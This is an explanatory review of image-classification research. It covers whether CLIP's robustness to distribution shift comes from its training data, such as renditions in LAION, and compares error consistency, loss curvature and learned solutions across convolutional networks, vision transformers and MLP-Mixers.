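Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether training images that resemble the test images explain CLIP's accuracy (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*). They removed duplicates from LAION and added ImageNet's training images, for a total of about 201 million images. For each sketch in the test set, they then found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images and left a dataset that was, by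 this measure, no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

A CLIP model trained without the closest matches to the test images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. The ImageNet line predicts about 14% for a model with its clean accuracy of 68.3%, so it kept about 30 points of effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images was not the main cause of this robustness.

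However, deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves other sketches in the data, including sketches of cats and less similar sketches of dogs. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier paper's most heavily pruned dataset, or more than 10 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

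The team then built a dataset of 57 million images that were almost certainly natural. They trained CLIP models on it and on two other datasets of the same size. The table gives the models' average accuracy on test sets from which the team had also removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
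| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. CLIP trained without renditions classified them about as accurately as networks trained on ImageNet. Leaving renditions out lowered accuracy on them by a similar amount for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs would probably not make up for the missing renditions.

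This experiment changes how to interpret the earlier 30-point gain. Most of CLIP's effective robustness on sketches comes from having trained on renditions, so sketches are hardly a distribution shift for CLIP, though users who need to classify them still benefit. The result also supports the main claim of Fang and colleagues and makes it more specific by identifying one property of the training data that matters.

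Renditions in the training data do not explain CLIP's gains on new photographs. All the CLIP models trained on LAION photographs, with or without renditions, had similar effective robustness on the average of ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Something else about web photographs must be responsible, although the filtering of ImageNet-A complicates this conclusion.

Two papers test CLIP on combinations missing from its training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trains CLIP on some classes in a given style and tests it on others in that style. CLIP showed only a weak ability to combine a known style with a known class. Its accuracy was lower when the training images in that style included some of the tested classes, and much closer to the best achievable when they included only other classes. A network trained on only some of the possible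 answers in a style may be biased toward those answers. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on combinations of concepts that never occur together in its pretraining data, and reports that the frequency of the individual concepts in those data predicts how well CLIP performs. Both papers suggest that CLIP's ability to generalize still depends closely on what its training data contain.

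### Which clean test set to use

Nearly all these comparisons measure clean accuracy on ImageNet. But for a network trained on other images, ImageNet is also a shifted test set. Such a network is likely to score lower on ImageNet than a network trained on it, so the line predicts a low shifted accuracy, which is easy to exceed.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that which models seem more robust can depend on the clean test set used as the reference. They made a second clean test set from YFCC images, using captions to assign ImageNet labels. At the same ImageNet accuracy, networks trained on YFCC mostly had higher ImageNet-V2 accuracy than those trained on ImageNet. When they plotted the same results against YFCC accuracy, the order reversed, and the ImageNet networks seemed more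 robust.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on ImageNet) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on the second set) + b

This replaces the line with a plane, whose parameters w₁, w₂ and b were fitted to networks trained on ImageNet, on the second dataset, or on mixtures of the two. The table shows average effective robustness when the second dataset is a 15-million-image subset of LAION. Because the fit includes all the networks, those trained on ImageNet no longer alone determine what counts as zero effective robustness.

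| Shifted test set | ImageNet networks, one reference | ImageNet networks, two references | LAION networks, one reference | LAION networks, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.5 | −0.5 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.6 | −0.7 | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | −1.9 | +1.1 | +4.2 | +1.8 |

With two references, the apparent advantage of LAION training nearly disappears. On ImageNet-R, R² rises from 0.216 for a line fitted to one reference to 0.982 for a plane fitted to both. A plane always fits at least as well as a line because it has one more adjustable number, so networks left out of the fit provide a better test. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, effective robustness fell from 38.9 points to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39.8 to 7.5 on ImageNet-R. But for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet after LAION pretraining,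 the plane's average error on ImageNet-Sketch was larger than the line's (7.5 points against 4.8).

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models do not have better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This seems too strong as a general statement, because their second reference is accuracy on LAION images, which partly reflects how much LAION-like data a network has seen. LAION contains many renditions, so holding that accuracy fixed removes much of the benefit of having seen sketches. The two-reference measure is useful for testing whether CLIP generalizes better from its data, and CLIP appears not to. But a LAION-trained network still classifies more sketches correctly than an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy.

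Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets treated as shifted may be less so for networks trained on web data, and that their method assumes the two clean test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted ones. The method also requires access to the training distribution. ImageNet is the right reference for Mixers trained on ImageNet alone, so this dispute does not affect them. It does affect the most accurate published Mixers, because Google pretrained them on its private JFT-300M collection, from which outside researchers cannot build the second clean test set.

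### Fine-tuning can remove the gain

Those Mixers also differ from CLIP in that Google fine-tuned them on ImageNet after pretraining. According to the theory, pretraining can raise a network above the line if the extra data contain information about the shift. Fine-tuning may then bring it back down.

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for several tasks. On CIFAR-10 and on satellite images (FMoW), pretraining raised both clean and shifted accuracy, but the networks followed the same linear trend between the two as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, the pretrained networks followed a separate trend, with higher shifted accuracy at the same clean accuracy. They suggest that the difference arises because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which would help with animals at new camera locations but not with satellite images,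 which are all taken from above.

They also applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, by restricting the networks' predictions to the matching classes. These networks were clearly off the line and closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its replication, CIFAR-10.2. This makes sense because the networks had not adapted to the original CIFAR-10 images. They still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2, so it is probably also a little harder.

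Shi and colleagues' results show the same pattern for CLIP. With ImageNet as the only reference, their zero-shot models trained on LAION had an average effective robustness of +6.0 points over four shifts. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, the average was −1.3. WiSE-FT, which averages a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, gave +8.3. A Mixer pretrained on a huge dataset could therefore end up close to the ImageNet line after ordinary fine-tuning, even if it was far above the line before.

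### When amount matters more than diversity

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the wildlife task, where pretraining does help after fine-tuning. They pretrained standard convolutional networks on different sets of images, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 wildlife photographs, and compared their trend lines.

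The amount of pretraining data affected robustness most. Networks pretrained on 5,000 ImageNet images were about as robust as those trained from scratch. Networks pretrained on 25,000 images, a fifth the size of the fine-tuning set, were clearly more robust, and larger subsets increased robustness further.

Most changes to the content of the images had little effect:

- Pretraining on 600,000 images of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on about as many images of animals, although the task was to recognize animals.
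- With the total number of images fixed, it made no difference whether they came from many classes or few.
- Reducing the number of subclasses within each class to a third had no effect either.
- iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, worked about as well as ImageNet.

Coarser labels reduced robustness, but pretraining with only five broad categories was still better than no pretraining. Computer-generated fractals improved robustness much less than photographs did, the largest effect of any change in image content. Realistic images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images and slightly less well at a million.

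Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the quantity of pretraining data is the primary factor in effective robustness. This can be reconciled with Taori and colleagues' finding that the amount of data does not matter, because Taori and colleagues varied the number of images from the distribution that defines clean accuracy, while Ramanujan and colleagues kept the wildlife training set fixed and varied the number of images from outside that distribution. With no outside images, their networks were trained from scratch. Their result therefore fits the view that a new source of data is needed, and adds that it must supply enough images.

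The benefit also seems to level off. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million images and then fine-tuned on the wildlife photographs fell on the same trend line as networks pretrained on the 1.3 million images in ImageNet.

The finding that diversity matters little is harder to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' explanation of CLIP's robustness. The type of shift may account for the difference. New camera locations mainly change the background, lighting and viewpoint, which vary in almost any large set of photographs. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change how an object is depicted, which models do not learn from ordinary photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues caution that some other tasks, such as FMoW, show no robustness benefit from pretraining, and that nobody has identified what distinguishes these tasks.

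### Does the benefit depend on architecture?

In their benchmark, Tang and colleagues pretrained several networks on ImageNet-21k, and the ViT gained far more than the ResNet. This seems to conflict with the idea that the training data decide effective robustness, because the same data should then have the same effect on different architectures.

| Network | ImageNet-A, before and after | ImageNet-C score, before and after |
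|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.1% → 8.1% | 41.4 → 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.8% → 23.1% | 29.9 → 50.2 |

However, the ViT also had much more clean accuracy to gain, since it reached only 66.7% on ImageNet under the aligned recipe, against 76.3% for the ResNet. Based on the three-point line for convolutional networks in the same benchmark, the ViT would need a clean accuracy of 80.7% to explain its new ImageNet-C score of 50.2. That is realistic, since the ViT-B/16 that Benz and colleagues tested, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, had 81.4%. The ResNet would need 77.1% to explain its score of 42.7, less than a point above where it started. The calculation extrapolates the line by more than four points for the ViT, but it shows that higher clean accuracy could explain both gains on ImageNet-C.

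Better training also accounts for much of the ViT's improvement. Without extra data, the recipe designed for transformers produced more than half of the ImageNet-C gain that came with ImageNet-21k pretraining.

The same recipe raised accuracy on ImageNet-A only to 6.5%, so most of the gain there came with the extra data. However, the bend in ImageNet-A would produce the same pattern. With that recipe, the ViT's clean accuracy was 75.1%, just below the bend. Above the bend, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises at least eight times as fast as clean accuracy, so the ViT's gain of 19.3 points would require less than 2.5 points of additional clean accuracy, and the ResNet's gain of 6.0 points would require less than one. The filtering against ResNet-50s may have helped the ViT further.

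These results therefore show that architecture influences how much a network benefits from more data, but not that pretraining gives ViTs more effective robustness than ResNets. A ViT overfits more than a ResNet when trained on ImageNet alone, so extra images raise its clean accuracy more, and its accuracy under shift rises with it. The same should apply to a Mixer, which also gained a lot of clean accuracy from JFT-300M.

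The evidence that architecture does not matter is also limited to natural shifts, where architecture made a difference of only a point or two on ImageNet-V2 in the controlled experiments. Fang and colleagues and both teams led by Mayilvahanan did not test corruptions, where patch size, attention and the training recipe each made a difference of several points.

### What follows for Mixers

None of these studies pretrained a Mixer on web images and measured its effective robustness. Tolstikhin and colleagues report high clean accuracies for their JFT-300M Mixers, but clean accuracy alone cannot show whether a network is above the line. Pretraining on JFT-300M does not guarantee effective robustness either, since the ResNet-101 trained on it was slightly below the line on ImageNet-V2.

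The closest evidence comes from ResMLP. In the rough calculation from leaderboard figures, pretraining ResMLP-B24 on a larger dataset slightly raised its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but left its effective robustness almost unchanged, as is often the case for convolutional networks on that test set. But this result covers only one network and the mildest shift, where even CLIP-style training on LAION changes effective robustness by only a few points.

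Varying the renditions in the pretraining data would be a better test. One could train a Mixer, a ResNet and a ViT as CLIP image networks on the 57 million natural images, and again with 13 million renditions swapped in. If robustness depends on the pretraining data rather than the architecture, all three should be near the ImageNet line on sketches when trained without renditions and far above it when trained with them. If only the Mixer stayed low when trained with renditions, its weak prior would be limiting what it can learn from them. If it rose above the others when trained without renditions, that would be the best evidence so far that having fewer built-in assumptions can help a network generalize to sketches.

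## Whether equal robustness means that networks have learned the same thing

On new photographs, Mixers score within about three points of what their clean accuracy predicts. One could argue from this that a Mixer learns much the same thing from ImageNet as a ResNet does. If a weak prior led training to a qualitatively different solution, the argument goes, the network would rely on different image features. Those features would hold up differently when the images change, so Mixers' accuracy would differ more from the prediction.

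The inference that networks with different features would leave the line is weak. In the Gaussian theory, linear classifiers fall near one line even if they put their weight on entirely different coordinates. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers, which learn no features, share a line with ResNets. Similar errors are one possible reason for a line, as Mania and Sra argue, but a line can exist without them.

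### Same accuracies, different images

Suppose two networks each classify 800 of 1,000 clean images and 600 of 1,000 shifted images correctly. They occupy the same point on the plot, so they have the same effective robustness against any baseline. The number of images that only one of them gets right can still vary enormously:

| Errors of the two networks | Clean images only one gets right | Shifted images only one gets right |
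|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 320 | 480 |
| No errors in common | 400 | 800 |

The accuracies cannot reveal which row applies, so one has to compare the answers image by image. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) start from the premise that two systems with the same strategy should make errors on the same images. Their measure, error consistency, is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of images that both networks get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). κ is 1 when the networks get the same images wrong and 0 when their errors are independent. If they have no errors in common, κ is −0.25 on the example's clean images and −0.67 on the shifted ones.

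The correction for chance is necessary because any two accurate networks agree on most images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, give the example of two systems, each with 95% accuracy, that agree on at least 90% of images even if they never get the same image wrong.

### What a departure from the line would show

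If two networks have the same clean accuracy but their shifted accuracies differ by three points, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 3% of the shifted images. A departure from the line therefore proves that two networks behave differently, but not that the difference is qualitative or that architecture caused it. Replacing some of a ResNet's answers with random guesses also moves it off the line, and chance can do the same.

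In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test images. To see how much such networks differ on other images, they trained 50 ResNet-50s, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a much larger ResNet pretrained on JFT-300M, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs, in percent, with each corruption at its highest severity.

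| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

Under pixelation, the ResNet-50s' accuracy varies more than twenty times as much as on clean images. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a Mixer's three-point lead over a ResNet on this one corruption would be very weak evidence of a difference between the architectures. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict which runs did best under a corruption.

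Averages over many corruptions vary less between runs than scores on single corruptions, because a run that did well on one corruption was not clearly more likely to do well on another. If a ResNet-50's scores on the four corruptions in the table vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The published Mixers' lead of five to eight points on ImageNet-C as a whole is therefore unlikely to be due to lucky seeds.

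ObjectNet shows more clearly that networks with similar accuracy can make different predictions. The 50 ResNets all scored close to 25.9%, but any two of them gave different labels to 51% of the images on average. On ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, they disagreed on 24.5%. These figures apparently include cases where both labels are wrong. The networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe, and were at nearly the same point on the plot.

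### Which choices change the errors

If retraining the same network changes its answers this much, the effect of architecture has to be compared with the effect of retraining. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made this comparison with 82 networks in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They used a ResNet-50 with 76.5% clean accuracy as the reference and counted the ImageNet test images that only one network in each pair classified correctly. Their main comparison includes only networks with 74% to 78% accuracy, so differences in accuracy have little effect. The values of κ below follow from the published accuracies.

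| Difference from the reference ResNet-50 | Images only one gets right | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 8.5% | 0.76 |
| Training settings | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.76 |
| Another convolutional architecture (16 networks) | 10.3–12.7% | 0.64–0.71 |
| Attention (ViT-B/16) | 14.7% | 0.60 |
| Contrastive training on ImageNet (SimCLR) | 12.8% | 0.65 |
| CLIP, with a classifier trained on ImageNet | 16.9% | 0.54 |
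| CLIP and ALIGN, zero-shot | 21.4–23.0% | 0.37–0.40 |

(ALIGN is a Google model that, like CLIP, learned from captioned web images.)

If the networks' errors were independent, the middle column would be about 36%, so all these networks share many errors. Using another convolutional architecture adds two to four points of disagreement beyond what retraining the ResNet-50 produces. The ViT adds six points, and the zero-shot models add 13 or 14.

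The Mixers score one to three points lower on ImageNet-V2 than ResNets with equal ImageNet accuracy, which guarantees that the two differ on only 1% to 3% of the ImageNet-V2 images. Two ResNet-50s with different starting weights already differ on 8.5% of ImageNet images, and the accuracy trend line would not reveal a difference of that size.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that models' errors differ more when their training methods differ more, with starting weights mattering least and datasets most. The averages support this order, but the categories overlap. For example, a ViT-S/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k differs from the ResNet on 12.5% of images, less than the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone. CLIP and ALIGN also differ from the ResNet in both data and training objective, and in zero-shot use they have no classifier fitted to ImageNet. The ViT comparison similarly involves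 more than one difference, because the ViT had its own training settings and is about two points less accurate.

CLIP and EfficientNet also disagree with the ResNet-50 in different ways. CLIP did better than the ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on nature. EfficientNet, a different convolutional architecture, tended to be more confident than the ResNet on the images that only it got right, but these images didn't belong to any particular group of classes. If "qualitatively different" means having different areas of competence, the description fits CLIP much better than EfficientNet.

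Combining networks gives the same ranking. Averaging the ResNet's predictions with those of a retrained copy raised accuracy to 77.3%, with the ViT's to 78.9%, and with ALIGN's to 83.4%, although ALIGN alone scores only 75.5%. The team also pooled the internal features of two networks and selected the most diverse ones. Reaching 76% accuracy took 2,304 features from two copies of the ResNet, 1,392 from two architectures and only 512 from a ResNet and CLIP, so each network had evidently learned something useful that the other had not.

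This comparison has no Mixer, but *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) included several in a related one. It took 466 pairs of networks from the timm library and measured how many test images one network got right and the other missed. Even networks up to 20 percentage points less accurate than their partner got about 2% of images right that the partner missed, compared with 0.03% for a network with random weights.

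In a further 400 pairs, they tried to transfer such knowledge from one network to the other. Three of the 20 receiving networks were Mixers, and each missed a significant share of images that its partners classified correctly. The partners included ResMLP and gMLP, which correctly classified images that convolutional networks missed. So the images that one family classifies correctly are not a subset of those that the other does. But that is also true of two ResNet-50s with different starting weights, each of which gets about 4% of images right that the other misses. We can therefore infer little about architecture from the existence of such images.

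### Why different networks share errors

High overlap is also ambiguous, because some photographs have a wrong label or show several objects, so nearly any network will miss them, and others are easy for every network. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of a ResNet-18 in *Trivial or impossible*, changing one thing at a time, such as the optimizer, the order of the data or the architecture. κ was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture altered the errors about as little as random variation in the hardware did.

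All 13 variants were right on 48.2% of the test images and all were wrong on 14.3%. If their errors had been independent, then at their average accuracy of 69%, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of the images. The pattern was similar for 11 very different networks, including a ViT, CLIP and a BagNet. They disagreed on only 42.5% of the images, not counting those on which a single network differed from the rest.

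When Meding and colleagues removed the images on which the networks agreed, κ fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They take this as evidence that different priors lead to different decisions, and that the easy and impossible images had hidden these differences.

This conclusion needs care because removing only images on which networks agree leaves every disagreement in place. For the ResNet-18 variants, the reported averages imply that κ must fall from about 0.7 to about 0.3 by arithmetic alone. The team points out that any given pair could still have agreed on the remaining images, but the averages rule this out for the average pair. A low κ after filtering is therefore poor evidence that networks use independent strategies, just as a high κ before filtering is poor evidence that they share one. The informative comparison would be between a Mixer's overlap with a ResNet and the overlap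 of two Mixers trained from different seeds, with all the networks at the same accuracy.

Networks also share errors under distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks on 17 shifted test sets. On sketches, most made very similar errors, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers and whether or not they were trained with labels. Some networks with far more training data, such as CLIP, made errors more like people's.

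Their explanation is that networks trained on the same data may all learn the same shortcuts, such as using grass to recognize cows. Weak priors would not prevent this, because a more flexible network can still use those shortcuts. If this is right, a ResNet-50 should share more errors with a ViT than with a very restricted network such as BagNet-9, which processes only tiny pieces of the image. It should also share more errors with another architecture trained on the same images than with a second ResNet-50 trained on very different images. Geirhos and colleagues report evidence for both predictions.

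A weak prior thus allows a network to learn a different solution but doesn't force it to, as a restrictive prior can. By this reasoning, a Mixer trained on ImageNet should make many of the same errors as a ResNet. None of the 52 networks was a Mixer, so this remains a prediction.

Among the most accurate networks, even the types of error are similar. The 2024 paper *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* sorts errors by likely cause and compares the share that remains unexplained. At equal accuracy, this share differs only slightly between 28 convolutional networks and 79 transformers, all trained on at least 50 million images. As accuracy rises, it falls somewhat faster for transformers than for convolutional networks on organisms, and more slowly on artifacts. Two networks can still make the same types of error on different photographs.

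### The curvature of the solutions

One can also compare networks by their trained weights instead of their answers. Chen and colleagues measured how steeply the training loss rises around these weights. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance r in the most sharply curved direction raises the loss by about ½λr², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They also measured the average loss after small random changes to all the weights.

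| Network | Largest curvature λ | λ, with SAM | Loss after random changes | Loss after random changes, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 180 | 42 | 2.39 | 2.16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 739 | 21 | 6.66 | 0.96 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1,644 | 23 | 7.78 | 1.01 |

A move of r = 0.05 in the worst direction would raise the loss by about 2.1 for the ordinary Mixer, 0.2 for the ResNet, and 0.03 for the Mixer trained with SAM.

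Without SAM, the networks with weaker priors ended up in sharper regions of the loss landscape. The ViT's curvature was four times the ResNet's, and the Mixer's was nine times the ResNet's. Removing the softmax from the ViT, which lets patches mix more freely, raised its curvature from 739 to 1,236. With SAM, the order reversed, and the ViT and the Mixer each had about half the ResNet's curvature.

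The Mixer's architecture was the same with and without SAM, so its weak prior did not make a sharp solution inevitable. Convolution's constraints seem to steer ordinary training away from sharp solutions. A Mixer lacks those constraints, but SAM can compensate by explicitly searching for flat regions, and it also raised the Mixer's clean accuracy by 11 points. However, SAM contains no information about images, and these measurements do not show that the Mixer learned anything resembling convolution.

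They do not show that the sharp and flat solutions compute different functions either. For example, a network might multiply its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, with a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both turn every x into x, and both have zero loss. At such a minimum λ = w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the same function can have about fifty times the curvature. In larger networks whose nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero, one can also scale up one layer and scale down the next by the same factor without changing any output.

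Curvature is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained one ViT-B/16 with SAM and another with strong augmentation. The models reached 79.9% and 79.6% clean accuracy, but the largest curvature of the loss was 21 for the first and 1,659 for the second. Their losses after random changes to the weights were much closer, at 0.96 and 1.23, because augmentation had flattened the loss in most directions, though not in the most sharply curved one.

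A behavioural test did separate these two ViTs. The team blended pairs of training images in equal parts and counted how often each network predicted neither of the two classes. The ViT trained with SAM did so for 39.6% of the blends and the one trained with augmentation for 21.4%. The augmentation included mixup, so the second network had already been trained on blended images. The two networks learned different functions even though they had the same architecture and training photographs and almost the same accuracy.

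### Fully connected networks that start as convolutional ones

One can also test directly whether a network with a weak prior can hold a convolutional solution. A convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer where most of the weights are zero and the rest repeat from position to position, so a much larger fully connected network can exactly reproduce any trained convolutional network. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, used this to remove a network's prior partway through training.

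They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, reaching about 72% accuracy, and saved it at several points during training. They then copied each saved version into a fully connected network and trained that for another 100 epochs, with every weight free to change. An ordinary fully connected network of the same size, started from random weights, reached only about 55% to 57%. One started from a copy of the untrained convolutional network reached 62.5%. The copy made after about 20 epochs ended up more accurate than the convolutional network it came from.

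The released networks remained mostly convolutional, although they were no longer constrained to be. The weights that convolution would have set to zero made up at most 8% of the total size of the weights, compared with 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. These extra weights learned faint silhouettes of objects. They were useless on their own but improved accuracy in combination with the convolutional part. The results were qualitatively similar for AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

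One architecture with almost no prior can thus learn two quite different functions from the same images. The accuracy gap of 15 points means that the networks' predictions differ on at least 15% of the test images. The weak prior allowed the convolutional solution, but training from random weights failed to find it. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) likewise interprets the experiment as showing that such solutions are hard to reach by gradient descent. The experiments used small images and did not measure accuracy under distribution shift, so it is unknown whether the two solutions would fall on the same line.

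More data and augmentation can close part of the gap without a convolutional start. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained plain fully connected networks, whose prior is much weaker than a Mixer's. Their best network trained from scratch reached 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on ImageNet, compared with 93.2% and 69.7% for a ResNet-18. After pretraining on 12 million images from ImageNet-21k, a larger version reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 43.3% on ImageNet.

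Augmentation was essential to this. Without it, a network pretrained on the 12 million images scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, less than a network that had seen only CIFAR-10 with augmentation. With augmentation, the networks also learned more localized first-layer weights. Convolutional networks have localized weights by design, so cropping and flipping images apparently teaches a network some of what convolution builds in.

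The networks' remaining errors suggest gaps in what they learned. On ImageNet, averaging the predictions for 100 random crops of each test image raised accuracy from 43.3% to 51.5%. On CIFAR-10, where objects usually fill the centre of the image, the gain was only 1.3 points. Bachmann and colleagues infer that the networks have trouble locating the object. A convolutional network should have less trouble because it applies the same weights everywhere, so the two kinds of network probably fail on somewhat different images. But Bachmann and colleagues did not compare errors image by image, or measure how much a convolutional network gains from the same crops.
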